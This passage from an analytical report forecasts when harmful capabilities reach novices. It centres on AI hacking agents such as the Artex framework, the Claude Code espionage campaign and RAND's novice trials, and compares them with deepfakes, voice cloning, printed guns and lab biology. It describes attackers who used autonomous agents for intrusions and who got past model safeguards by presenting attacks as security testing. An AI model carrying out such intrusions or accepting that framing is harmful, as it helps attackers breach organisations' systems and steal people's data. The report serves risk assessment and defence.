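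Attacks on practice targets have also become very cheap. Wiz reports an average of $0.77 and 4.3 minutes per solved challenge. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, reports in *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* that agents solved nine of ten challenges, several for less than a dollar each. These figures include the cost of failed attempts. One of the cheap challenges resembled a flaw that had earned its finder a $3,000 reward. The cost rose 2 to 2.5 times when the agents had a broader area to search, which is closer to what a real attacker faces.

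The user still has to choose a target, avoid getting caught and turn the break-in into money. That last step was the one malware kits never did well, and the RAND studies did not test it.

### Whether beginners gain more than experts

If AI makes up for missing skill, beginners should gain more from it than experts. The RAND trial found tentative evidence of this, but results from NeuroGrid, a large hacking contest, were mixed. The training company Hack The Box ran the three-day, 36-challenge event and published the analysis, which compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams.

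| AI teams' result compared with human-only teams | All teams | Best teams |
|---|---|---|
| Solve rate | 3.2 times | 1.69 times (top 5%) |
| Tasks completed in the same time | Up to 1.4 times | Up to 4.1 times |

*What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (Help Net Security, first row) suggests that AI narrows the gap between weak and strong teams. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026, second row) suggests the opposite. Both could be right, because they use different measures. AI may help weaker teams solve at least one challenge, while strong teams use it to do far more work. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the others, which supports the first half of that explanation.

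The contest is poor evidence about novices because people who enter such contests usually have some training. Teams that chose to use agents may also have been better organised already, and the top 5% of the AI teams was only six teams. The best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team, so AI had not replaced the highest level of skill in that contest.

Mitchell reports weaker outcomes for less skilled teams that used AI. This may be because beginners ask bad questions and can't tell when an answer is wrong, as happened with some participants in the biology studies. RAND's second study suggests that these weaknesses matter less with agents, at least on challenges where the agent can check whether it has succeeded.

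### Offenders with chatbots in 2025

Several people with limited skills used AI to help commit computer crimes in 2025. In February, Japanese police arrested three teenagers who had used ChatGPT to help build a program that opened mobile-phone contracts on other people's accounts. They also needed stolen passwords, which ChatGPT did not supply. In August, Anthropic described a ransomware seller who seemed unable to write the difficult parts of his programs without its model Claude. He sold the finished programs for $400 to $1,200, so his customers needed even less skill than he did.

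The best-known case from the same Anthropic report involved someone more capable, a criminal whom Anthropic considered sophisticated. He used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. According to an analysis of this case and others, reported in Security Affairs' *Cybercriminals Are Leveraging Autonomous AI Offensive Security Agents*, human expertise was still essential for inventive attacks and strategic decisions.

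In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code for espionage. This was the first known large campaign that an AI system mostly carried out itself. The agent did 80–90% of the work, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. But the attackers were not novices, and they had built their own software around the agent.

The campaign also showed a problem with judging attackers by the techniques they use. Anthropic scored it at 100, the maximum on its risk scale, although the group used about as many techniques as medium-risk offenders. The danger came from how an agent strung the techniques together. Investigators who take a long list of techniques as a sign of expertise will find it harder to tell a skilled group from a beginner with a good agent.

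Even so, the International AI Safety Report for 2026 concluded that AI still couldn't reliably carry out attacks from start to finish without people, according to TechInformed. RAND published its follow-up a few months later.

### Artex and Cairn

Artex is a free program that directs a team of AI agents through a break-in, from studying the target to copying its data. A developer calling himself Autumn-27 released it in July 2026 for companies that want to test their own security. Artex contains no AI model, so the user connects it to one and describes the goal in ordinary language. It is one of several such tools. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) discusses Artex and another free tool, Cairn, and reports that hackers with these tools were getting into company networks within hours.

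Criminals began misusing Artex within weeks. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert issued on 13 November, reports that malicious use had begun by August. Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), issued on 5 December, extended the warning to similar tools.

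Google described the same change. According to its *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), the most advanced attackers were only beginning to move from prompting chatbots to using agents in September. By 16 November, according to Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), threat actors were increasingly using teams of autonomous agents. A week later, McCarthy and Ramati wrote in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (2026) that successful attacks by agents had grown explosively in three weeks. They work for Wiz, which sells protection against such attacks.

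The attacks did not depend on the best AI. Vehent (2026) notes in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* that the early campaigns used middling open-weight models and no previously unknown flaws. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These models showed no obvious safeguards when the attackers presented the work as security testing. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can close the accounts of people who misuse their models, but nobody can cut off someone running an open-weight model on their own computers.

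The developer removed Artex from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October after reports of misuse, but this had little effect. For *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, Cox (2026) spoke to several people who were still giving it away, and there is also a paid version.

It's hard to say how many people use Artex. In early November, researchers found over 1,600 Artex control panels that anyone could reach over the internet. A later count in The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) found 8,427, 90% of which first appeared after the developer withdrew the program. The second count added up internet addresses over almost six months, so it may count some users more than once. Both counts miss panels on private networks, and some of the owners are security researchers or testers, as ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) points out.

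### Novices or professionals

The FBI's November alert warned that Artex lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once. ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) repeated the point for the public. This describes what the tool makes possible. The cases that investigators have published mostly involve other kinds of attackers:

| Case | Reported scale | Attackers |
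|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code, disclosed November 2025 | 80–90% of the work automated | Chinese state-sponsored group |
| South Korean financial institutions, September–October 2026 | 7 institutions; data on about 67,000 people | Unidentified; after money |
| ConnectWise, October 2026 | More than 2,250 customers' accounts affected or targeted | Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state |
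| Theft of access to AI models, reported November 2026 | Large, with no total given | Several groups that Amazon links to China |
| Theft of login details, reported September 2026 | Large; built and launched in under six hours | One criminal of unknown skill |

ConnectWise sells software for managing other companies' computers. The FBI's November alert originally said that the attack had enabled access to the 2,250 customers' accounts. The copy in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published six days later, mentions only attempted sign-ins. It is therefore uncertain how many customers' systems the attackers entered.

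Amazon's findings are consistent with skilled groups working faster. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that one operation stole the keys customers use to pay for AI models, then used them to run the agents that looked for more keys, a scheme that someone had to devise. The FBI similarly expects small groups to run more campaigns at once. Some state groups have gone further and are building their own automated tools, according to Google research reported by SecurityWeek.

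The six-hour case is closer to what a novice might do. CyberInsider, reporting the same Google research, describes a financially motivated attacker who built the whole operation with a team of agents. But a professional could also have used agents to save time, so the speed of the work doesn't show whether the attacker was a novice or a professional.

It is unclear how experienced the South Korean attackers were. They got in through neglected web services, with no new exploits, and left Artex's settings and session records on their own servers, where the security company CrowdStrike recovered them. McCarthy and Ramati likewise obtained one operator's leaked logs. These lapses, like the thousands of exposed control panels, would be unsurprising from inexperienced people, but professionals have made the same mistakes. The South Korean attackers also stole data from seven financial institutions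 in a few weeks, which suggests some organisation.

Published cases are also a biased sample, so the absence of confirmed novices is weak evidence that there were none. Security companies write about attacks on banks and government suppliers, and about attackers they can link to a state. A teenager who used Artex to deface a local shop's website would probably never appear in a report. The FBI's second notice can't fill this gap because it gives no number of incidents.

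*CISA warns attackers use AI agent frameworks like ARTEX and PentAGI* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that the American cybersecurity agency CISA found the tools made attacks faster and broader without changing the methods. Ordinary precautions therefore still stop many of these attacks. Artex also sends large amounts of traffic, which defenders can detect if they react in time. Amazon executives said much the same in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026), but added that attackers can still blend in.

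These findings partly answer the objection that RAND's test machines had no defenders. The FBI reports that Artex is good at finding systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals and old services, and many of those are effectively undefended too. But the FBI also reports that security software blocked some attempts to spread to a network's central servers.

### Harder attacks and the $1,000 exploit

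Opus 4.6, one of the two models that solved RAND's challenges, did not complete an attack on a larger simulated network that AISI uses for testing. The attempt cost about $85, according to Crosley in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*. Neither test included defenders, but longer and more varied attacks required a more capable model.

The gap is closing. Sperisen and colleagues cite AISI's assessment that models like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations, may soon solve all such simulations. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models in 2026 and found that one could carry out an entire intrusion, while many of the others could find flaws, write exploits and gain access. Booz Allen argues that a model can be dangerous without completing an attack, because doing part of it saves the attacker time and expertise. This is true for attackers who can do the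 rest themselves, but partial help is much less useful to a novice.

Individual difficult steps in hacking have become cheap. Crosley reports that GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes and cost $1.73 to solve a problem that had taken an expert about 12 hours. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that an open-weight model could build exploits for web browsers for about $1,000 each. Browsers are among the best-protected programs that ordinary people use, and $1,000 is within the range that criminals on the Russian market paid for exploits in the 2010s. However, the exploits those criminals bought already worked and often came with support.

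Epoch AI's result is about price and doesn't establish that a novice could do the same. Someone has to choose a promising flaw, set up the work and recognise whether the exploit is reliable. The attacker then has to deliver it before automatic updates make it useless. In September, Anthropic described a similar result, in which a researcher directed an open-weight model that turned the published details of a Chrome fix into a working exploit. Wiz found that agents have more trouble with flaws in large programs than with badly configured web and cloud services.

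In *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (2026), Larsen reported that Google's analysts had identified the first criminal use of an exploit that they believe AI helped develop for a previously unknown flaw. There is no indication that the criminal was a novice.

### Dates and readings for hacking with agents

In early 2024, DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* found no evidence that a language model could complete several phases of an attack on its own. Developments since then have come close together. In this section, simple attacks are those on undefended systems with known weaknesses, and hard attacks are long intrusions into networks with working defences.

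| Type of attack | First demonstration | Public code | Packaged tool | Hosted service | Wave of novice harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | By 2025 | By July 2026 | By April 2026, after installation | No clear date | Unknown; attacks with Artex from August 2026 |
| Hard | By November 2025, with skilled people in charge | – | None that works for novices | None known | None documented |

Claude Code counts as the packaged tool for simple attacks, although its makers built it for programming. Artex was the first widely used free tool made for attacks, and users still have to do some of the setup themselves.

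The ability to carry out simple attacks has probably passed from experts to novices, likely by April 2026 at the latest. The agent the RAND researchers used needed no expert guidance, cost very little, and required only the skill to install a program. This conclusion would be wrong if beginners fail at a step the researchers did without thinking about it. There is no sign that novices can carry out hard attacks. The attackers known to have managed them had experience, and the models that come closest to working alone are expensive or restricted.

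The lead times below run to April 2026:

| Indicator | Signal | Date | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest results | Claude finishes in the top 3% of a student contest | Reported August 2025 | 8 months |
| Use by experts | Agent does most of the work in an espionage campaign | November 2025 | 5 months |
| Trials with novices | No clear benefit on whole attacks | Ended January 2026 | No signal |
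| Price | All of RAND's challenges for under $20 | April 2026 | None |
| Free tool made for hacking | Artex | July 2026 | −3 months |

The trial with novices was the most direct of the five measurements, but it would have misled a forecaster. It tested people using the chatbots of August 2025, and by the time RAND published the results on 28 May 2026, agents that could solve the same challenges were already on sale.

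## Which indicators moved before the crossing

No indicator gave useful notice in every case. A program that novices could run without coding usually came out before novices caused large-scale harm, but the gap ranged from zero to about ten years. Hosted services opened much closer to when that harm began, mainly because novices often get the capability from the service itself.

### The seven cases side by side

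Two of the seven cases have no crossing date, because exploits reach novices one flaw at a time and there is no public evidence that novices can build a virus from its genetic sequence. The dates for the other five vary in quality. The table uses DDoS attacks to represent malware kits, because the evidence of use by novices is clearest for those attacks, and fake nudes to represent face swapping. The date for guns is the year police cases rose.

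| Case | First demonstration | Public code or design | Packaged tool | Hosted service | Crossing or first wave | Lead time of the packaged tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware kits (DDoS attacks) | 1990s | By 2000 | By 2008 | Early 2010s | By 2018 | About 10 years |
| Software flaws | Differs by flaw | Differs by flaw | Differs by flaw | Differs by flaw | No single date | – |
| Face swapping (fake nudes) | By June 2019 | By July 2019 | June 2019 | By September 2019 | By July 2020 | Up to 13 months |
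| Voice cloning | 2016 | June 2019 | June 2019 | January 2023, for anyone's voice | January 2023 | 43 months |
| 3D-printed guns | 2013 | May 2013 | None | None | 2021 | No tool; about 8 years from the first design |
| Laboratory biology | 2002 | 2002 | None | Parts of the work only | None known | – |
| Hacking with AI agents (simple attacks) | By 2025 | By July 2026 | By April 2026 | No clear date | By April 2026 | None |

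The ten-year figure for DDoS attacks is probably far too high. It counts up to the closure of webstresser.org in 2018, but people with no training could already buy attacks in the early 2010s.

The next table shows what a forecaster could have seen in the two years before each crossing. It leaves out DDoS attacks because their dates are too vague. For comparison, it includes laboratory biology as it stood in December of each year.

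| Case and date | Two years before | One year before | At the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake nudes, July 2020 | FakeApp, free and with tutorials; needs a graphics card and hundreds of pictures | DeepNude, free or $50; runs on an ordinary computer from one picture | Telegram bot, free or about $1.50; needs a phone and one picture |
| Voice cloning, January 2023 | Free toolbox with a set-up guide; needs technical skill and five seconds of speech | Same toolbox; the best research system still sounds clearly different from the speaker | Free website; the user uploads a recording |
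| Printed guns, 2021 | Free designs and guides; few police cases | A reliable design with full instructions | Same design; still needs a printer and practice |
| Simple hacking, April 2026 | No evidence that a model can complete several phases of an attack alone | Chatbots help unskilled offenders write parts of their programs | An agent solves RAND's challenges for under $20 |
| Laboratory biology, December 2026 (no crossing known) | DNA at under ten cents a base; published methods | Models beat virologists on written tests; most novices fail in the laboratory | Models give better advice; no new laboratory trial |

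Yearly checks would have shown changes before most of these crossings. Voice cloning is the exception, because the tools and services novices could use hardly changed between January 2021 and January 2022. A year with little change is therefore weak evidence that a crossing is far away.

### Skill, cost and tools

Earlier falls in required skill can warn of a crossing, though they are hard to interpret. The last fall is the crossing itself, so it gives no warning. FakeApp removed the need to program 30 months before the first good evidence of fake nudes on a large scale, but virus generators removed the same need in 1990 and no wave of amateur viruses followed.

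As with malware kits, a list of the steps left to the user is a better guide, but experts who compile one can easily overlook steps they do without thinking.

Cost gave no clear signal in any of the five dated cases. Face-swapping and voice-cloning software was free years before most people could use it, and printer prices fell gradually over a decade. Low prices for novices appeared at the same time as the crossing, as with ElevenLabs' free website and RAND's agent, which cost $20 to run.

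This is because there is no price for a novice's success until a product exists that novices can use. Before then, the only prices available are those experts pay, which can fall for years without helping anyone else.

Packaged tools were released longer before the crossing than hosted services were, but the lead time varied so much that a release date alone is a poor basis for a forecast. The difficulties that remained with each tool explain much of this variation. DeepNude required almost no work from the user, whereas the voice-cloning toolbox took technical skill to install and produced mediocre copies.

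Of the indicators, the opening of hosted services came closest to the date of the crossing. Sites offering fake nudes opened at most about ten months before the first documented wave, and ElevenLabs gave novices voice cloning the day it launched. This indicator works only if the service does the harmful task itself. Lyrebird's website let people clone only their own voices, and customers who rented the Blackhole exploit kit still had to find victims. The opening of a suitable service is a good indicator of when a crossing happened, but it usually comes too late to predict one.

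### Tutorials, input and demand

Tutorials for virus kits, face swapping and voice cloning appeared with the tools or within weeks of them, so they gave no separate warning. The beginners' tutorials for face swapping followed demand, since the Reddit forum was already open when they appeared.

3D-printed guns are a partial exception. A full guide to a working design appeared about a year before police cases rose, though the number of guides would not have helped forecast the rise.

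The number of pictures needed to make a fake nude fell about a year before the crossing, and the amount of recorded speech needed to clone a voice fell 55 months before. This indicator worked better for nudes because collecting pictures had been one of the hardest parts of making them, whereas the main obstacle with voices was the quality of the copy. The indicator is worth watching only while getting enough input is what stops people, and it has no obvious equivalent for guns or laboratory work.

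Demand was a better predictor of what novices would do than of when they would do it. Requests on Reddit pointed to the main victims of fake images about two and a half years before Sensity's count.

The way people express demand matters because requesting a particular picture, making a payment or replying to a seller's advertisement takes more commitment than downloading a gun file.

### Cronin's and Tucker's lists

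Two security scholars had drawn up criteria for this kind of forecast before most of the crossings in the table. Audrey Kurth Cronin studied the spread of dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle in her book *Power to the People* (2019). She concluded that terrorists and insurgents look for weapons that are accessible, cheap, simple to use, transportable, concealable and effective, as Hammes (2020) explains in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*. They also favour weapons that suit many situations, work well with other technologies, carry symbolic meaning and can be used in unexpected ways. According to a summary from Air University Press, the technology is also "no longer cutting-edge".

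Her data on dynamite suggest that access was important. Of 1,291 reported bombings, the vast majority took place within 150 miles of a factory making high explosives. Some of that pattern may reflect where industry and people were concentrated.

The seven cases most strongly support two of her less obvious criteria, effectiveness and a good fit with other technologies. Printed guns were accessible and fairly cheap for years before they were reliable. Virus generators did little harm until office email programs gave a worm a way to spread. Simplicity matters too, but it is close to the definition of a crossing. Low price and accessibility seem necessary but don't help much in predicting when a crossing will happen, since synthetic DNA has been cheap for years.

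Symbolic meaning was not a useful indicator for the Liberator, which got enormous attention but little use. The evidence that novices use older technology is mixed. Exploit kits relied on old flaws, and the early Artex attacks relied on middling AI models, as Cronin would expect. But ElevenLabs' cloned voices were new, and 4chan users misused them within a week. *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (Cronin, 2020) observes that companies now design technology for people who don't need to understand it. A hosted service can therefore give novices a new capability almost as soon as experts have it, so "no longer cutting-edge" may be becoming a less useful criterion.

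Jonathan Tucker, an arms-control specialist, edited *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2012), which rated 14 biological and chemical technologies on the same criteria. *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, Michael Moodie's review for the Arms Control Association, describes the method. Contributors rated the risk of misuse as high, medium or low on four criteria: accessibility, ease of misuse, the magnitude of possible harm, and how soon misuse might happen. They used five others, such as the technology's maturity and whether it is mainly hardware or information, to judge how easily governments and professions could control it.

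Accessibility and ease of misuse fit the cases about as well as Cronin's equivalents. Magnitude helps to decide which technology deserves attention first, but it doesn't predict a crossing. A rating for how soon misuse might happen needs other evidence to support it, because that is what the forecaster is trying to predict.

Tucker used the distinction between hardware and information to judge how well a technology can be controlled, but it may also help forecast when a capability will reach novices. Printed guns took eight years to reach them, and novices are not known to have mastered the laboratory work after 24 years. Both require physical skill. But capabilities that depend only on information don't always reach novices quickly; virus generators, for example, did not.

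Tucker doubted that anyone could predict whether a particular technology would be misused, especially early in its development. His method assumed that some people would want to misuse it, because evidence about motives was too thin. Moodie objected that intent belongs in the assessment, and that another group of experts might have given different ratings. The cases support Moodie on intent. Demand for fake nudes was obvious from the start, and the lack of biological attacks is hard to explain by difficulty alone.

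In *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), the political scientist Deborah Avant points out that almost all of Cronin's criteria also describe technologies that spread because they are useful. A forecaster who used such lists to raise the alarm about every cheap, accessible and simple technology would raise far too many false alarms.

### Two predicted waves that have not been seen

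Researchers have published adversarial attacks on image classifiers for over a decade. These attacks make small, calculated changes to a picture so that the software mislabels it. CleverHans, a free software library with tutorials, has given programmers code for such attacks since 2016, but criminals seem to have made little use of the published methods, code or tutorials.

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue that most companies face too little risk to justify the cost of hardened models. They examined eight supposedly real-world examples of attacks on machine learning, including image systems, spam filters and translation software. Many took place in an academic setting or involved nobody who intended harm. Attacks also become much less reliable outside the laboratory. In one evaluation, they succeeded at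 most 33% of the time when the attacker had imperfect knowledge of the model, compared with 100% when the attacker knew everything.

Criminals also have easier methods. The phishing pages that confused one security company's image classifiers in July 2022 usually had blurred, cropped or altered logos, which require no machine learning. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) says newer adversarial attacks are still theoretical and that researchers have judged attacks less strictly than defences. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an earlier conclusion that there is no concrete evidence that real attackers use the calculations behind adversarial attacks to get past network-intrusion detectors. Such use would be hard to recognise, so the lack of evidence doesn't rule it out.

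Satellite-navigation spoofing, which broadcasts false signals so that a receiver calculates the wrong position, caused a similar alarm. *Assessing the Spoofing Threat* (Humphreys, Ledvina and colleagues, 2008) described a portable device for spoofing civilian GPS. Humphreys said the commercial alternative was a signal simulator costing nearly half a million dollars. In August 2015, RNT Foundation's *Cheap GPS Spoofer Changes Everything* reported on a conference talk explaining how anyone could spoof GPS with a $300 radio. The price of getting started had fallen by a factor of more than 1,600, although the simulator and the radio are different kinds of equipment.

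C4ADS (2019), a research organisation that documented Russian spoofing, predicted that the technology's low cost, availability and ease of use would also empower insurgents, terrorists and criminals. Cronin lists nearly the same reasons. Spoofing did become common, but mainly because armies used it. In *GPS Spoofing* (2024), OPSGROUP, an association of flight-operations staff, attributed almost all the spoofing then affecting civil aircraft to conflict zones and said military units operated the equipment. CANSO, the air traffic control industry's association, likewise reported in *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026) that interference had increased since August 2023 without anyone directly targeting civil aviation.

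Aircraft data would probably miss someone spoofing a single lorry or ship. In June 2020, UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Evidence Suggests Low-Cost GPS Spoofer* reported incidents that affected only one ship, which Todd Humphreys took as a sign that somebody was selling a cheap device. Its buyers could have been novices, so the judgement that spoofing was a false alarm is provisional. Cheap jammers, which block the signal, had also been on sale for over a decade, and a driver who only wanted to hide a vehicle's position didn't need to fake it.

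### How false alarms change the count

Most of the seven cases are well documented because the capability spread or because many people expected it to, which creates selection bias. Studying capabilities that spread can show how often a signal came before a crossing, but a forecaster needs to know how likely a crossing is once a signal appears.

In the table below, a signal is public code, a design, a method or a packaged tool that appeared at least a year before the crossing. If there has been no crossing, the signal must be at least a year old. The table has two entries for malware kits and omits software flaws.

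| | Crossing or wave followed | None documented |
|---|---|---|
| Signal at least a year before | 4: DDoS attacks, fake nudes, cloned voices, printed guns | 4: virus generators, building a virus from its sequence, adversarial images, satellite spoofing |
| No such signal on record | 1: simple hacking with AI agents | Not counted |

share of correct warnings = signals followed by a crossing ÷ all signals

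The share is 4 out of 4, or 100%, if only the capabilities that spread to novices are counted. It falls to 4 out of 8, or 50%, when the four that have not spread are included. If a warning had to come true within five years, the one about printed guns would count as wrong, and the share would be 3 out of 8, or 38%.

The true share may be below 50%, because forgotten predictions are harder to find than famous ones. Ten more false alarms would lower it to 4 out of 18, or 22%. The share could also rise, because novices could still cross the line in laboratory biology or satellite spoofing. A prediction now counted as a false alarm would then count as a very early warning.

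A signal's value depends partly on how many capabilities gave no signal and never reached novices. Suppose that half of the capabilities with a signal reached novices, and that one capability without a signal did too. If 19 others gave no signal and never reached novices, the rate without a signal would be one in 20, and the signal would be very informative. If there were only one other, the rate would be one in two with or without a signal, and the signal would be worthless. EPSS has the data to make this comparison for software flaws, but nobody has a comparable list of harmful capabilities.

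Cronin's defence of her choice of cases shows why such a list is hard to find. In her reply to reviewers, reported by Law and colleagues, she explains that she never intended a random sample. She wanted to know why two technologies had such a large effect, and she also considered why explosives such as ballistite, guncotton and gelignite failed to catch on as dynamite did. Her approach is reasonable for explaining dynamite's success, but for forecasting, the explosives that failed deserve just as much study, because a 19th-century observer would not have known which one to worry about.

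Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer. An article from the Hoover Institution says that strategic surprises rarely come without warning, and cites DeepSeek's R1 model, whose development was visible in papers and patents for months. But all its examples are surprises that happened. To judge how useful such papers and patents were as warnings, someone would also have to count similar ones that led to nothing.

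### What seven cases can establish

The single case of printed guns is enough to disprove the idea that a free design soon leads to widespread use, and hacking with AI agents is evidence against relying on years of notice. The cases also support some explanations because they fit very different capabilities. For example, the importance of the hardest remaining step fits both viruses and cloned voices.

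These cases cannot provide a typical lead time or a reliable probability. Even if the eight signals in the count were a random sample, a 95% interval for the share of correct warnings would run from about 16% to 84%. The cases also aren't fully independent. Fake images, cloned voices and AI agents all benefited from the same advances in machine learning, and 4chan users were early adopters of both fake images and cloned voices.

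The choice of indicators has the same weakness as the choice of cases. The number of photographs needed looks like an excellent indicator because it fell shortly before fake nudes became common, but the equivalent measure failed as an indicator for fake voices. A fair test would require forecasters to name the indicator, and the level that counts as a signal, before they know the outcome, which they can still do for laboratory biology. One possible signal is a service that builds a virus for customers with no training, but past experience suggests it would appear too late to serve as a warning. A better one might be a trial in which a specified share of novices completes the whole sequence of laboratory tasks.

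## Putting a date on a crossing

A forecaster who has chosen an indicator can turn it into a date in three ways: extend a trend in price or ability, ask experts, or take something the best AI models can do now and add the time that freely downloadable models usually need to catch up. For AI hacking, adding the catch-up time has been the most accurate method so far, but it predicts when anyone can download a capable model, and novices may succeed earlier or later than that.

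### Extending a price trend

Suppose a harmful task costs C today, a novice can spend B, and the cost falls by a factor of f every year. After t years the task costs C ÷ f^t. Setting this equal to B and solving for t gives:

t = ln(C/B) ÷ ln(f)

If a hypothetical task costs $10,000 and a novice has $100, the cost has to fall 100-fold before the novice can afford it. That takes about 2.9 years if the cost falls 5-fold a year, 2.0 years at 10-fold and 1.8 years at 13-fold. If the task really cost $20,000, the 10-fold date would be less than four months later, so an error in the starting cost matters little. An error in f, the factor by which the cost falls each year, matters more, and published estimates of f differ widely.

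Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tracked the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering between April 2024 and October 2025. For the models that offered the best value at the time, the cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found a 13-fold yearly fall since 2023 on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill.

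*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed 21,024 advertised prices for 3,208 models and found a much slower decline, with quality-adjusted prices only about halving each year. Zhu measured the whole market, but a novice needs only the cheapest model that can do the job, so the other two estimates fit the formula better.

| Estimate | Yearly fall | Time from $10,000 to $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, models with the lowest science scores | 1.7-fold | 8.7 years |
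| Zhu, whole market | 2.1-fold | 6.3 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, best-value models | 5- to 10-fold | 2.9 to 2.0 years |
| Roodman | 13-fold | 1.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, models with the highest science scores | 31-fold | 1.3 years |

Prices tend to fall fastest for abilities that only the best models have, so a forecaster worried about a new ability should probably look at the lower rows. But Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models produce much more text while reasoning and companies charge by the amount of text. If the same were true of the harmful task, f would be 1 and the formula would give no date.

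A single example can be very misleading about how fast prices are falling. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) reports that the cost of answering a science question fell from $0.30 to $0.0004 in under 18 months. That roughly 725-fold drop works out to at least 80-fold a year, six times Roodman's average.

None of these tests involves hacking or laboratory work. Software engineering is the closest to hacking, but there Gundlach and colleagues had only 21 prices for 19 models, too few to show that the cost had fallen.

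Better evidence on hacking comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared the costs of pairs of models on tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, cost $15.17 a task. If costs fell 10-fold a year, the same work would have cost about $7.00 by June, when the open-weight GLM-5.2 came out, and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, the cost fell much further than that trend predicts. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, so a model released five months later should have cost about $4.80, but DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Some of that gap probably isn't due to progress, since Opus 4.5 may never have been the cheapest model able to do those tasks.

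### How far a price forecast can miss

Farmer and Lafond worked out how large such errors should be in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They took historical costs for 53 technologies, made forecasts from past dates using only the data available then, and compared the forecasts with what happened. In the simplest version of their model, costs follow a steady trend with random surprises each year, and the typical error is:

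error = K × √(T + T²/m)

T is the number of years ahead, m is the number of years of past data, and K is the size of a typical yearly surprise, measured on a logarithmic scale. T is under the square root because surprises add up over time. The T²/m term is there because the forecaster has to estimate the trend from limited data, and the effect of a small mistake in the slope grows with T.

AI price records are short, so this example uses m = 3. It also assumes a K of 0.5, which would mean that costs in a typical year end up about 65% above the trend or 39% below it. For a forecast two years ahead, the error is about 0.91, or a factor of 2.5. The invented task, forecast to cost $100 in two years, would then have roughly a two in three chance of costing between $40 and $250. With costs falling 10-fold a year, that range is equivalent to about five months either way. Five years ahead, the error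 is a factor of more than six.

This is probably optimistic. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve quickly tend to improve unevenly, and AI prices are falling very quickly. Their full model also lets one year's surprise carry over into the next, which makes the errors larger.

### Why an affordable price is not a crossing

The price formula gives the date when someone who can already do a task can afford to do it. This is the date of the crossing only if money was what kept novices out. For voice cloning, the formula would have been about three and a half years too early, giving June 2019, when the first free toolbox came out.

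DNA is a stronger warning against dating a crossing from falling prices. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate that the price of AI has fallen four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing. Yet DNA sequencing and synthesis both became cheap, and no novice is known to have built a virus.

Hacking with AI agents has the same problem. AISI tests models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A full-length attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. All three prices are within a $100 budget, but GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11 and DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. When no attempt succeeds, the cost per success is undefined.

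### Extending a trend in ability

Measuring what models can do avoids part of this problem. Lyptus Research gave models 291 hacking tasks and, with the help of ten security professionals, estimated how long each task would take a human expert. It then found the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, that length has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. By early 2026 it was about three hours for the best models.

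To date a longer task, a forecaster counts the doublings still needed:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ current length)

AISI's 20-hour network can serve as a test. GPT-5.3 Codex, from February 2026, managed 3.1-hour tasks when Lyptus limited how much text it could process, and 10.5-hour tasks when Lyptus raised the limit fivefold. If that length doubles every 5.7 months, models would manage a 20-hour task about 15 months after February 2026, in May 2027, based on the first figure, or five months after, in July 2026, based on the second.

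The second forecast was about right. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that by summer 2026 the best publicly released models had finished the network in six and seven attempts out of ten. AISI also lets models process far more text than Lyptus did, so the higher starting figure was the fairer one. But the two forecasts differed by ten months, which is a lot given that they used the same model and trend, and one network is a weak test of a trend based on hundreds of tasks.

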